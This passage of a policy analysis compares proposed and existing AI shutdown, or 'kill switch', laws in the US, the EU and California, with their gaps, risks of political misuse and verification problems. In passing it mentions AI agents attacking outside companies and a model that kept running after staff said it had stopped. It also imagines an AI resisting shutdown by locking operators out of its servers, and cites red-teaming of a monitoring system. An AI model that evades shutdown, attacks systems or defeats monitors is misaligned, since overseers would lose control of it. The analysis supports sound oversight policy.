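The bill is better suited to models that misbehave than to people who misuse them. If criminals used a jailbreak to attack a power company, DHS would have clear authority to act only after the attack had caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would also not have covered Grok's sexualised images, because Grok was doing what its users asked and the bill measures harm in deaths and dollars.

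The draft does not limit the government's export controls, so officials who wanted to avoid a report to Congress or a formal appeal could issue another order like the one in June. A law meant to make emergency stops more accountable would need to apply the same safeguards to such orders.

### The European Union's two approaches

Different articles of the EU's AI Act give different people the power to stop a system. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A recruiter could use this to stop a screening tool that was rejecting every older applicant, but could not stop the underlying language model for anyone else.

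The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 93 gives the Commission a much broader power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, The Next Web reports. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall also covers copies already in use. The Next Web describes this as the authority that American lawmakers are still trying to create with their bill.

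The European Commission's power is over the EU market. OpenAI says that the model behind the breach was internal and never placed on the market, so it is unsettled whether the AI Act applies to it. A model that the Commission removed from the European market could also keep running in an American data centre, whereas DHS could order a company to stop the model itself. China's regulators can already suspend a public AI service, but that power is also aimed mainly at what users see.

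Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used Article 93, because the AI Office, which supervises these models, publishes nothing about it. The American draft has a similar weakness, because freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit under it. This exemption is sensible for security details but would also hide many incident reports.

### California's vetoed bill and its return

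In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under its control. This requirement did not depend on sales, so it would have covered an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach much more clearly than Lieu's bill does.

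Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Newsom changed his position after AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026. On September 18, he told state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The results include a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

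According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down, and would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

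| Law or proposal | Who could order a stop | Does it reach an unreleased model in testing? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, after a covered incident | Probably not | In a House committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Unsettled | Available since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Nobody directly, but developers had to be able to stop | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
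| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials, if a company refuses to act | Depends on the eventual bill | Not yet a bill |

Federal law could still override parts of California's plan. A rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on incident reporting and outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws. Lieu also opposes federal standards that would prevent states from setting stricter ones.

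### Services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a government order could take a model away from businesses that have done nothing wrong, and suggests that businesses keep a backup model ready.

This is good advice for one business, but it may fail if thousands follow it at once. Suppose three providers have equal shares of the market and the government shuts one down. If its customers divide evenly between the other two, each gets 50% more traffic. Providers without that much spare computing power would have to slow their services or turn customers away.

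Disabling one feature or slowing the model would do far less damage than shutting it down, so DHS has good reason to make these gentler measures compulsory. The draft requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. It would be better to require DHS to weigh the harm of stopping the model too, since a hospital might depend on it.

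The draft also provides no compensation for losses from a mistaken order. Critics cited in an October news item on Congressman Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page call kill-switch proposals "more political theater than workable policy" and warn that they may leave liability unresolved. Paying for every interruption could make officials afraid to act in a real emergency, so compensating only for orders that a court finds unlawful would be a reasonable compromise.

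### Political misuse

A government that can shut down a model in an emergency might use the same power against a company it dislikes. Charles (2026) warns in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim".

DHS would have to determine that an incident had occurred, consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report to Congress. A company could also go to court. These safeguards reduce the danger of abuse, but they are weaker than they look because the president appoints both of those officials and the head of DHS, and the draft sets no deadline for the report. The definition of loss of control is also so broad that an administration that objected to a chatbot's political answers could probably find a technical incident to justify an order.

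The power to suspend individual users has its own risks. After an incident, DHS could order a company to suspend an account that DHS itself had identified as likely to break the terms of service, and many companies' terms are broad enough to cover a great deal of ordinary speech. The proportionality requirement should prevent the worst abuses, but limiting these orders to accounts connected with the incident would be safer.

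An expiry date would help with both problems. If every order lapsed after, say, seven days unless a judge renewed it, DHS could still act within hours but would soon have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration. Under the current draft, an order can continue indefinitely, and the company has to start the court case.

### Models that anyone can download

A company can stop a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. The bill may also not cover the developer of a free downloadable model, since it applies only to developers that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism and earn $500 million from it. SB 1047 addressed the problem of downloaded copies by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

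In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu argues for urgency because "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights are not public, are already hacking other companies. This is a sound reason to start with those models. A shutdown law would still be worth having even if it covered only part of the danger.

It will become less adequate if downloadable models reach the same abilities. Requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would then effectively ban them from releasing weights, and the benefits of letting researchers inspect and adapt models would be lost. AI chips that run only with authorisation could in principle stop downloaded copies, but Axios notes that countries with access to these chips would need to coordinate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced ones. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when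 it revises the bill's definitions, but the draft gives no guidance on what it should conclude.

### Checking that a model has stopped

Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who advised on California's recommendations, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)). An inspector can confirm that particular servers are idle but would find it much harder to confirm that no copy of the model is running elsewhere.

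Even the company may not know whether a model is still running. OpenAI had to shut down another version of the breach model six days after staff had reported that none was running. The draft would probably excuse such a mistake, because it excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That is fair to a company acting in good faith, but it means DHS couldn't rely on the company's confirmation until DHS had finished its own inspection.

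Regular drills would help, and California's recommendation that developers demonstrate a shutdown is better than simply requiring them to maintain the capability. Drills give limited evidence, however. A system that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten independent drills in a row:

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

Ten successful drills therefore can't rule out a failure rate that would be alarming in a real emergency. They also reveal little about a model that tries to avoid being stopped. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Controls that the model can't reach, such as a separate way to cut power and network connections, would partly solve this problem. Companies would also have to protect those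 controls from hackers, who could use them to take a widely used service offline.

Outsiders should therefore try to defeat the controls before an emergency. When METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. The draft requires an inspection only after DHS has ordered a stop and the company has reported that it complied. A yearly test like METR's would give DHS a much better idea of whether an order would work.
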